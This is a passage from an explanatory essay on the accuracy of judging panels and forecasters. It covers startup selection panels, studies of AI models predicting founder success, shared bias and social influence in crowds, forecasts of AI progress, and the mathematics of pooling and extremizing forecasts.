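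Gius suggests that ideas only some experts believe in face less competition, because an idea everyone likes soon attracts rivals. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Disagreement predicted revenue and the estimated probability of a sale or listing only among the half of startups with the more unusual descriptions. Divisive startups also closed no more often than others, which suggests that disagreement was not just a sign of risk.

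Investors would still find this result hard to use. With five judges, chance typically moves the standard deviation of their scores by about a third in either direction, so a 20% difference between two startups means little. The evidence also has gaps, because Gius found outcome data in one commercial database for only 1,060 of the startups and in another for only 742, and the probability of a sale or listing was mostly a forecast by the data company PitchBook.

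A panel's accuracy also depends on who is on it. In *Noise or Signal?*, Rietzler and Zhang (2026) examined 91,423 evaluations of 19,152 startups that applied to a large accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. Each startup had nearly five evaluations on average, and the accelerator assigned evaluators partly at random, which makes comparisons between panels fairer. Among high-scoring startups, panels with a mix of professions predicted funding and survival better than panels with only one. Their written comments also covered a wider range of considerations. The averaging formula implies that mixed panels will predict better if people from different professions share fewer errors.

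### Can AI models pick founders?

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to predict founders' success from 9,000 anonymised profiles of their education and careers. Most of the founders had started companies in the United States between 2010 and 2018. A founder counted as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on the stock market at a value above $500 million. By this measure, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

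Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.9% of startups at the same early stage succeed in the market. They included a higher share of successes in their dataset to make the results more stable, but this also raises every model's precision. GPT-4o, for example, picked 16.2% of the successful founders and about 3.9% of the unsuccessful ones (calculated from its precision). Among 1,000 founders with 90 successes, that gives about 15 correct picks and 36 wrong ones, a precision of 29%. If only 19 of the 1,000 were successes, it would give about three correct picks and 38 wrong ones, a precision of 7%.

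The table applies the same calculation to other models. It assumes each would pick the same share of the successes and the same share of the failures in the market as it did in the test. The last three rows show the actual results of investors and of the market as a whole.

| Forecaster | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | Precision with 1.9% successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |
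| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 19% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 3% |
| Leading venture capital firms | – | – | 5.6% |
| Y Combinator, a startup accelerator | – | – | 3.2% |
| All startups | – | – | 1.9% |

Several models seem to beat the best investors, but those with high precision often picked very few founders. The detailed results imply that DeepSeek-V3 chose only 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of whom succeeded. Some successes may also have been easy to spot. In one part of the data where several models were unusually precise, Chen and colleagues traced this to founders who had already sold or listed a company for more than $500 million.

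The investors faced a different task. They choose among the companies that approach them and compete with other investors for the best ones. They also had to consider companies that became moderately successful, which seem to fit neither of the test's definitions of success and failure. Leaving those companies out makes successes and failures easier to tell apart.

A model's training data may also include what happened to a founder. When Chen and colleagues removed founders' names but did little else to disguise their profiles, GPT-4o's precision was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% on more thoroughly disguised profiles. They suspect the difference arose mostly because the model recognised founders, although the lightly disguised profiles also contained more detail. In a separate test on 300 successful founders, a model with web search identified 77% before full anonymisation and 15% afterwards.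 For a model without web search, the figures were 17% and 1%.

Two studies from 2026 tested AI systems on the records of real investors. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which copies of one language model collect facts about a startup, then write and criticise arguments for and against investing. The system was tested on 259 European startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021. The study counted a startup as successful if it had raised a series A, a further large round of funding, by September 2025, and 25% had.

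Bae and colleagues conclude that their system matches the precision of human investors, but this is a weak standard. The funds had invested in only six of the startups, and two of those succeeded. Six random picks would include at least two successes almost half the time. In the final test, the system's ranking of the startups had an average precision of about 24% across all possible cut-offs, roughly what a random ranking would achieve. The system did better on the startups that the researchers had used to choose its settings.

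In *DealsFlow*, Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result from the records of Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager. A language model rated each investment's original presentation to investors, then reviewed its ratings and could only lower them. Among 142 investments at least three years old, the system scored a surviving investment higher than a written-off one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking investments by the size of the fund's first payment, a rough guide to its confidence, put the survivor higher 51% of the time, and a simple formula based on sector, stage and payment size did so 64% of the time.

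Hindsight could account for some or all of the system's advantage. The system searched the web without a date limit, and the web has more information about successful companies. It found outside support for 64% of the factual parts of its assessments of investments that had more than doubled in value, and for 38% for investments the fund had written off. The model's training data also extended to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. *DIALECTIC* restricted its searches to information from before each investment decision and found little or no forecasting skill, though the two studies also differed in their models, companies and measures of success.

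Both studies involved people with a stake in venture capital. Two of the *DealsFlow* authors work at the fund manager whose investments they analysed, and two venture capital firms funded *DIALECTIC*.

Testing a model without hindsight would require recording its predictions about new companies and waiting for the results. That takes years, by which time the model is out of date. These studies do not yet show whether the latest models can pick ventures better than experienced investors.

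### Why is skill at picking ventures hard to measure?

Most studies include only ventures that have already passed some selection, which hides part of the judges' skill. Suppose the judges' scores explain 25% of the variation in success among all applicants, and the organisers keep only the quarter with the highest scores. If scores and success both follow bell curves, the same scores explain only about 7% of the variation among those who remain.

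Selection of this kind was strong in Nigeria. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians have a university education, compared with 64% of the applicants whom the competition invited to training. Education may matter for running a business, but it could no longer distinguish the remaining applicants very well. Even so, the judges rated the plans from very poor to excellent, and McKenzie and Sansone found no sign that the firms with the lowest scores did worse than the rest. The British fund's records cover only companies that its investment committee had already approved, so we can't use them to judge how well the committee rejected bad proposals.

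Ratings can also change what happens to a venture. Winners get money and publicity, while a founder may give up after a poor score. *Learning and Success in Entrepreneurship* (Howell, 2016) used data from nearly 100 competitions and found that negative feedback made founders more likely to abandon their ventures. Judges' rankings also predicted later funding and employment independently of who won, but some of that link could come from the feedback. The MIT study largely avoids this problem because founders never learned how many mentors were interested, and each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered.

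Later funding is an imperfect measure of a venture's success because it depends on what other investors believe. If judges and investors all overrate the same fashionable industry, the judges' favourites will raise more money whether or not they become good businesses. The judges' forecast will then look accurate because the funding it is checked against reflects the same error.

Short follow-up also distorts results. None of the 73 investments that Sapphire had made in the previous two years had been written off, so the year of investment alone distinguished survivors from write-offs 72% of the time across the whole portfolio. The AI system did about as well on the older investments, which is why Tang and colleagues left the recent ones out of their main test. Large successes take even longer to appear. Chen and colleagues note that startups typically need eight to twelve years to reach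 a stock market listing, a sale or a very large round of funding. The studies in Nigeria and Ghana followed firms for two or three years.

Finally, a few very large successes produce much of the return. Scott and colleagues cite research in which nearly three-quarters of venture-backed entrepreneurs received nothing when they left their company, while 2.3% received more than $100 million. In another study they cite, the best 6% of venture-backed American startups produced half of the total gross return. In Sapphire's portfolio of 243 investments, ten accounted for about half of the value.

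An investor's record therefore depends heavily on luck. If an investor backs ten ventures recommended by the panel in the opening example, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that none will succeed. An investor who picks ten at random, each with a 2% chance, still has an 18% chance of backing at least one success.

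## Can a whole panel be wrong in the same direction?

If all the judges in a competition overrate the same fashionable industry, adding similar judges will not correct the mistake. The mistake will not show in the scores either, because judges who share it tend to agree. Suppose a town has 50,000 inhabitants. One panel guesses 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000, and another guesses 30,000, 50,000 and 73,000. The first panel's average is 20,000 too low and the second's is only 1,000 too high, though the first panel looks more trustworthy because its guesses are close together. Such agreement shows that the members' errors are similar, but it is weak evidence that their guesses are right.

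### When does averaging help a biased panel?

A panel's average forecast can be badly wrong and still be a better choice than a single member's forecast. In *When is a crowd wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if an average of its judgements, weighted or not, has a smaller expected error than one member picked at random. If every member is equally likely to be picked and error is measured by squaring, a simple average never has a larger expected error than the random member. The link between error and spread guarantees this even if the members are biased or influence one another.

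For example, suppose three forecasters overestimate a firm's sales by 4, 8 and 12 units on average, and each also makes private errors with a variance of 60. Their mean squared errors are 76, 124 and 204, so a forecaster picked at random has an expected squared error of about 135. The average of the three forecasts is still 8 units too high on average, but its mean squared error is only 84, of which 64 comes from the bias and 20 from private error.

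The best of the three forecasters, at 76, beats the average. But the firm would gain from this only if it picked that forecaster at least 91% of the time, assuming it otherwise chose between the other two at random. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude more generally that an individual can be expected to beat the simple average only if the user almost always chooses a highly skilled one.

They also found that averaging helps most when members' judgements differ systematically, rather than when they are merely independent. If the third forecaster were 12 units too low instead of 12 too high, that person would be just as inaccurate, but the three biases would cancel and the average's mean squared error would fall from 84 to 20.

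### Football fans and point spreads

Fans who estimated each team's chance of winning predicted NFL games almost as well as the betting markets did. Fans can do much worse when they bet against a point spread. A bet on the favourite then pays only if the favourite wins by more than the spread, so a seven-point win loses the bet if the spread is ten points.

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had fans from across the United States bet more than $20,000 on NFL games over a season. The researchers had altered the spreads to put favourites at a disadvantage, so a wise crowd would have backed the underdogs. According to a University of Chicago summary, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans picked the favourites 89% of the time. When the researchers warned fans that they had raised the spreads, the figure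 fell only to 83%.

A larger panel makes this kind of mistake more often. If each fan independently has an 89% chance of choosing the favourite, a majority of a five-fan panel will choose it 99% of the time.

The bias grew over the season, so experience did not help either. Simmons and colleagues link this to how fans explained their wins and losses, which encouraged them to keep trusting their intuition.

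When the researchers asked fans to estimate the difference in points between the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. A fan who is sure that the favourite will win feels that backing it must be right, and may never work out by how much it will win. A fan who has to estimate the margin, and says seven points, can see that this is less than a spread of ten. The fans apparently knew enough to bet more sensibly, but did not use that knowledge when asked to choose a side.

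### What happens when people see one another's estimates?

Forecasters who are in contact can come to share each other's errors. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions about geography and crime, giving five estimates in a row for each. After every round, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and neither on the remaining two. They sat in separate cubicles and were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

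The table shows their first estimates, made before they saw each other's. The geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so a few huge guesses affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. For 10, 100 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 370.

| Question | True value | Median | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 130 | 132 | 2,644 |
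| Length of the Swiss–Italian border | 734 | 300 | 338 | 1,959 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 10,000 | 8,178 | 26,773 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 170 | 174 | 838 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 250 | 285 | 1,017 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 4,000 | 6,039 | 135,051 |

The students' median guess was too low on every question, and on three of them it was less than half the true value, so independent guesses did not scatter evenly around the truth. The ordinary mean was too high on every question because a minority of students guessed far too high. The direction of the panel's error therefore depended on how the researchers pooled the guesses. They judged the groups by the geometric mean, which was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77% of cases on the logarithmic scale, compared with 21% for the ordinary mean.

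When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The true value also moved towards the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide to the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that members of a biased crowd will gather more tightly around the wrong answer and seem to have reached agreement.

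The students also became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues treat this as unjustified because the group was no more accurate. But if a group's spread falls while its collective error stays the same, its members' average squared error must also fall. The feedback therefore made individual students more accurate on average, at least on the logarithmic scale, so some of their extra confidence may have been reasonable.

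The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw only the average. Most students' guesses were too low and the average was usually far too high, so moving towards it often brought their guesses closer to the truth.

Other researchers questioned how general the result was. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) called it surprising, because earlier research had found that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback improved accuracy. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* found that the wisdom of crowds holds despite partisan bias, although theories of polarisation predict that people who talk only to their own side will become less accurate.

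Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Suppose nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000, when the true value is 150. Their average is 1,090. After they talk, the group's answer is halfway between that average and the guess of the most influential member, who is equally likely to be any of the ten. Nine times out of ten, that member guessed 100 and the answer falls to 595, which is closer to the truth, but one time in ten, that member guessed 10,000 and the answer rises to 5,545.

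The researchers reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. Unequal influence tended to reduce a group's error when the first estimates included a few extremely high ones, and to increase it when the estimates were distributed more like a bell curve. Almaatouq and colleagues pooled estimates with the ordinary mean, which extreme guesses distort most. Discussion therefore had more error to correct than in the Zurich study, where the geometric mean had already reduced the effect of extreme guesses.

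### Economists often miss on the same side

Laboratory questions are often unfamiliar to the people who answer them, but professionals also share errors. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* used 15,455 forecasting contests from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. In each contest, a panel of economists, with 35 members on average, forecast one of 20 indicators for a particular quarter. The study compared the panels with ARIMA, a standard algorithm that extrapolates a series from its own recent values, on 13,893 of the contests.

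| Forecast | Average error, as a percentage of the true value |
|---|---|
| Closest economist in each contest | 15% |
| Panel's mean or median | about 20% |
| One economist picked at random | 22% |
| ARIMA | 31% |

The panel's error was below 5% in 58% of contests and above 10% in 28%. A few very large misses raise the averages, partly because a percentage error can be very large when the true value is close to zero. ARIMA beat the panel in 28% of contests, although it had only 12 quarters of data each time.

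These figures are hard to explain if the economists' errors were independent and scattered evenly around the truth. If those errors also followed a bell curve, pooling 35 forecasts with an average error of 22% would reduce the error to less than 4%. The closest economist would typically miss by about 1%, because with so many guesses on both sides of the truth, at least one would nearly always be very close to it. But the closest economist missed by 15% on average, which suggests that in many contests all the forecasts were too high or all were too low.

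The study uses a different test to reject the assumption that errors are evenly scattered. It measures how lopsided each panel's forecasts were, on the reasoning that errors should cancel less well in lopsided panels. The correlation between lopsidedness and the panel's error was only 0.03. This is weaker evidence than the error figures, because a panel's forecasts can be perfectly symmetrical around the wrong value, as the first panel's were when it guessed the town's population. A low correlation therefore does not show how much error the members share.

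*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), an earlier study of the same survey, made a more direct comparison by replacing the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias. The simulated panels' average beat most of their members in practically every contest, while the real panels' average did so in less than 70% of contests. The real panels' average beat every member in less than 2%.

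Reia and Fontanari also found that panels tended to make larger errors when their members disagreed more. Agreement may therefore be a somewhat useful sign of accuracy, although the later paper describes the link as not meaningful. Neither study separates bias from surprises.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Panels that forecast the progress of artificial intelligence have recently underestimated it by a large margin. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within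 six months usually took between six and 18 months.

The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most other people's but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
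| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

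Some forecasts were too high, and others were nearly right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that its measurable parts were arriving at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found much smaller errors in forecasts for 2025 alone. Its median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

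Some of the error probably came from an unexpected trend rather than a lasting bias. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the slower and faster trends. Anyone who reasoned that way would be too low on nearly every benchmark if the faster trend continued. Ten misses on ten benchmarks may therefore reflect a single misjudgment of the trend, and 18 months of results are weak evidence about the next 18.

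Another mistake was easier to avoid. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will guess too low while they are growing by a similar factor each year.

Pooling the forecasts of the superforecasters, the experts and the public could not have corrected an error that all three groups made. Adding company leaders' forecasts would have raised the average, much as adding a forecaster with the opposite bias improved the sales forecast. But company leaders have a commercial interest in optimism, and in early 2025 many people dismissed their forecasts as hype.

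### Do AI forecasters add independent opinions?

A panel that lacks independent members might add AI models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared such models' errors on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question based on its title and a background description. The correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77.

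Spiro infers that three such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula for averages with correlated errors gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 only for an unlimited number.

The questions dated from 2019 to 2025, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models' forecasts were extremely confident and correct. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

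But a high correlation does not prove that the models think alike, because their forecasts for each question are compared with the same outcome. If two people who know nothing each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question, and half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99 even though their guesses are unrelated. For the same reason, comparing 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human crowds can mislead unless the questions are the same and error is measured in the same way. Economists in the US survey had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8.

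All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared bias. Much of their error was also avoidable. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the pooled forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084 on the same questions. However, unlike the models, the users could follow the news.

Spiro also asked whether the models' errors had spread to people. Of the questions, 179 were open both before and after ChatGPT became available at the end of November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have forecast, but also towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, a model forecast ten points higher than the crowd's was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in the crowd's forecast, and the result was compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.7. A study of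 this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it does not rule out some influence.

The influence may instead have run mainly from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd and the models tended to be most biased on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but this could easily be chance, since there were only five topics and one of them had only six questions.

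The models in this test are now old, and AI forecasters have improved quickly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, in about a year to October 2025. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* still put the best AI systems slightly behind the best professionals and predicted that they would catch up in about six months. That forecast was also too slow. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test.

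de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, that August. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, could write that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Most of these systems come from specialist companies that build extra forecasting software around a language model. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

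Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI, which would help most if the two make different mistakes. Accuracy rankings do not show whether they do, because a very accurate system can still share its remaining errors with other forecasters. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current prediction market price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found that none clearly beat the price. The superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came closest to doing so. Forecasters who stay near the same price will share whatever error it contains.

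## Can a better way of combining opinions remove the remaining error?

A better pooling method can remove some of the error that a simple average leaves, but in practice most of it remains. The gain is largest when forecasters have different evidence, because a simple average doesn't make full use of that evidence.

### Two experts with separate evidence

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two experts each receive a signal that points to the right outcome 70% of the time. Given the outcome, errors in the two signals are independent. Each expert forecasts a 70% or 30% chance, depending on the signal, and so has an expected Brier score of 0.210.

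Both signals are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When the experts agree, they are right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84.5%, but their average is only 70% or 30%. When they disagree, the signals cancel out and the average of 50% is correct. The average has an expected score of 0.193, while someone who combines the signals correctly, saying 84.5% when both experts say 70%, has an expected score of 0.181. That is still 86% of a single expert's error.

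The table extends the example to larger panels of the same kind.

| Experts | Brier score of the average | Brier score of the correct combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.067 |
| Unlimited | 0.176 | 0 |

In an unlimited panel, 70% of the signals point to the right outcome. The average is then 58% if the event will happen and 42% if it won't, so its score never falls below 0.176. But anyone who knew that the signals were independent could tell the outcome by checking whether the average was above or below 50%.

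The experts' errors have a correlation of 0.84, so the average forecast of even an unlimited panel is only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. This limit applies only to averaging, so a better way of combining the forecasts might still reduce the error.

### Why averages are too cautious

Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast further from the prior, which is the chance of the event before anyone sees the evidence. When the prior is 50%, a common formula turns an average of p into:

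extremized forecast = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84.5%, which is the right answer for the two experts.

With other priors, moving the forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100% can be a mistake. Suppose the prior is 10% and two experts with independent evidence both say 20%. Each has found evidence in favour of the event, so the correct combined forecast is 36%, but the formula above gives 6%.

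*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that almost every common kind of average uses information inefficiently. In its example, one doctor looks only at a patient's scan and another only at a blood test. Each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy, so the mean and the median are both 90%. But if 80% of such patients are healthy and the two tests provide independent evidence, the correct probability is about 95%.

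The proof relies on the fact that calibrated forecasts vary more from case to case when they use more information. Someone with no information always states the base rate, while someone who knows the outcome always says 0% or 100%. A pooled forecast that uses all the panel's information must therefore vary at least as much as each member's forecasts, but averaging usually makes forecasts vary less. In the two-expert example, the variance is 0.040 for each expert's forecasts, 0.023 for their average and 0.069 for the correct combination.

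The result covers any method whose answer lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever the panel members disagree. A similar result holds, under some conditions, for large panels whose members make random mistakes. According to the paper, an average gives the right weight to information that everyone has and too little to information that only one person has. Averaging can therefore work well when forecasters rely on very similar information.

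### When does extremizing do harm?

Extremizing makes forecasts worse when the experts have the same evidence. If the two experts in the opening example had read the same signal, 70% would already be the right forecast. Moving it to 84.5% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231, making the pooled forecast less accurate than either expert's own.

The forecasts alone may not show whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. Each correctly gives a two-thirds chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the correct pooled forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw separate flips, it is four-fifths. One way around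 the problem is to ask forecasters for more than a probability, as in the "surprisingly popular" rule.

The partial information model shows how the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. It treats everything that determines the outcome as a pool of small pieces of evidence for or against the event, which happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of only part of the pool and uses it to work out the chance that the overall total is positive. The model assumes that these totals follow bell curves.

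Suppose that two forecasters each see a quarter of the pool and both say 70%. The correct pooled forecast is:

- 90% if they see entirely different parts
- 77% if half of what each sees is also visible to the other
- 70% if they see the same part

Extremizing also magnifies a shared bias. If everyone on a panel says 80% when the true chance is 70%, the formula with a = 2 moves the forecast to 94%.

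### What can an aggregator guarantee?

An aggregator is the person or program that combines the panel's forecasts into one. An omniscient aggregator is an imaginary one that sees every signal and knows how the signals relate to each other and to the outcome. No way of pooling can do better with the panel's information. But it still doesn't know the future, and it scores 0.181 in the two-expert example.

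Real aggregators usually see only the forecasts. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) asked how close such an aggregator can guarantee to get to the omniscient aggregator's Brier score on a single question, with no record of the experts' past forecasts.

If the signals can be related in any way, the aggregator can guarantee nothing useful. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different coin flip and must forecast whether the results match. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. The omniscient aggregator scores 0, but someone who sees only the two forecasts can do no better than to say 50%, which scores 0.25.

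Arieli and colleagues found much better guarantees for two experts in special cases. In one, one expert knows everything the other does and more, but the aggregator does not know which expert that is. A simple average can then score up to 0.0625 worse than the omniscient aggregator, which happens when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the outcome. A rule that takes account of how precise each forecast is never scores more than 0.0225 worse, and no rule can guarantee a smaller gap.

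In the other case, the two signals are independent given the outcome, as in the opening example. An aggregator who knew the prior could combine the forecasts perfectly. An aggregator who doesn't know the prior can use the average forecast as a guess at it and never do more than 0.0260 worse than the omniscient aggregator. For the two experts in the opening example, this rule gives the same answers as a simple average, so both do 0.012 worse.

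Larger panels make the guarantee weaker. As the number of experts with independent signals grows, the worst-case gap approaches 0.25, which is no better than the gap from always saying 50%. This is again because the prior is unknown. Suppose a thousand such experts all say 20%. If the prior was 10%, they have all found evidence for the event, so it is almost certain to happen, but if the prior was 30%, they have all found evidence against it, so it almost certainly will not.

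These are worst cases, and many real signals are easier to combine. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) studies signals that are substitutes, roughly meaning that each new signal is less useful to someone who already has the others. A second thermometer in the same garden is a substitute for the first. The two coin flips are the opposite, because each is useless without the other.

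Neyman and Roughgarden measure a forecast's improvement on the prior as a percentage of the omniscient aggregator's improvement. The table gives the percentages that three methods can guarantee under their definition of substitutes.

| Experts | One expert picked at random | Average | Extremized average, with the prior known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
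| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

For two experts, no method can guarantee more than 71% of the possible improvement without knowing the prior, or more than 76% with it. The percentages fall in larger panels because the omniscient aggregator has more information, not because adding experts makes the pooled forecast worse. Actual results can be much better than the guarantees. In the opening example, the average achieves 82% of the possible improvement and the extremized average achieves all of it.

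The same method works for point forecasts. Suppose economic growth has averaged 3% a year and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is about 1.3%. Extremizing moves this average further from 3%. Multiplying the distance by 1.5, for example, gives a forecast of 0.5%. For large panels, Neyman and Roughgarden recommend multiplying it by about 1.7.

### Can past forecasts reveal the best rule?

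An aggregator with a record of past forecasts and outcomes could try to learn the best rule from it. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, calculated how many past cases this takes. Let n be the number of experts, m the number of different signals each can receive, and ε the acceptable average squared gap between the learned forecast and the best one. Leaving out constants and some slowly changing factors, the aggregator needs at least:

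mⁿ⁻²/ε

Each additional expert therefore multiplies this minimum by m. If each expert receives one of five possible signals, going from five experts to ten multiplies the minimum by 3,125. It grows this fast because the aggregator has to learn how the experts' signals occur together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of experts.

If the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, roughly 1/ε² cases are enough, however many experts there are. The aggregator then only needs to estimate the prior, not the relationships between experts.

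Sometimes no amount of data is enough to match the omniscient aggregator. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives an example in which an event has an even chance and there are three independent signals, each right 75% of the time. One expert sees the first and second signals, and the other sees the second and third. If only the second signal favours the event, both experts say 50%, although all three signals together imply 25%. If only the second signal is against the event, both again say 50%, but the correct answer is 75%. The aggregator sees the same pair of forecasts in both situations, so a longer record cannot help it tell them apart. These two situations together make up 19% of cases and add about 0.012 to the average Brier score.

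Babichenko and Garber also found that, for many patterns of overlapping evidence, an aggregator can learn the best rule fairly quickly. But the pattern must stay the same, and if other conditions change over time, the aggregator must also know the prior.

### The surprising strength of equal weights

Simple averages often beat more complicated methods, a result forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". Lin and Chen suggest that small samples are one explanation. Several well-known studies had data on only 24 to 100 events. Past events may also differ too much from future ones to be a reliable guide, especially in politics.

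An example shows why equal weights are hard to beat. Suppose two forecasters have mean squared errors of 100 and 150, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their simple average has a mean squared error of 99. The best possible weights, 74% for the better forecaster and 26% for the other, reduce it only to 93. If an analyst estimates the weights from a small sample and gets them reversed, the mean squared error rises to 117.

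Unequal weights can still help when experts differ greatly in skill or have long track records. They improved forecasts of *Time* magazine's advertising and of the weather in US cities. Lin and Chen note that adjusting each expert's weight for past accuracy has improved some pooled forecasts.

### Weighting experts by their past performance

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before using their forecasts. Each expert answers questions from their own field, including some whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The expert gives a middle estimate for each answer and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing it. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

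*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies that used this method, with a total of 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of their ranges.

To check whether some experts were really better than others, the researchers shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times for every study. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. Some experts therefore do have more skill, so performance weights can reflect real differences between them.

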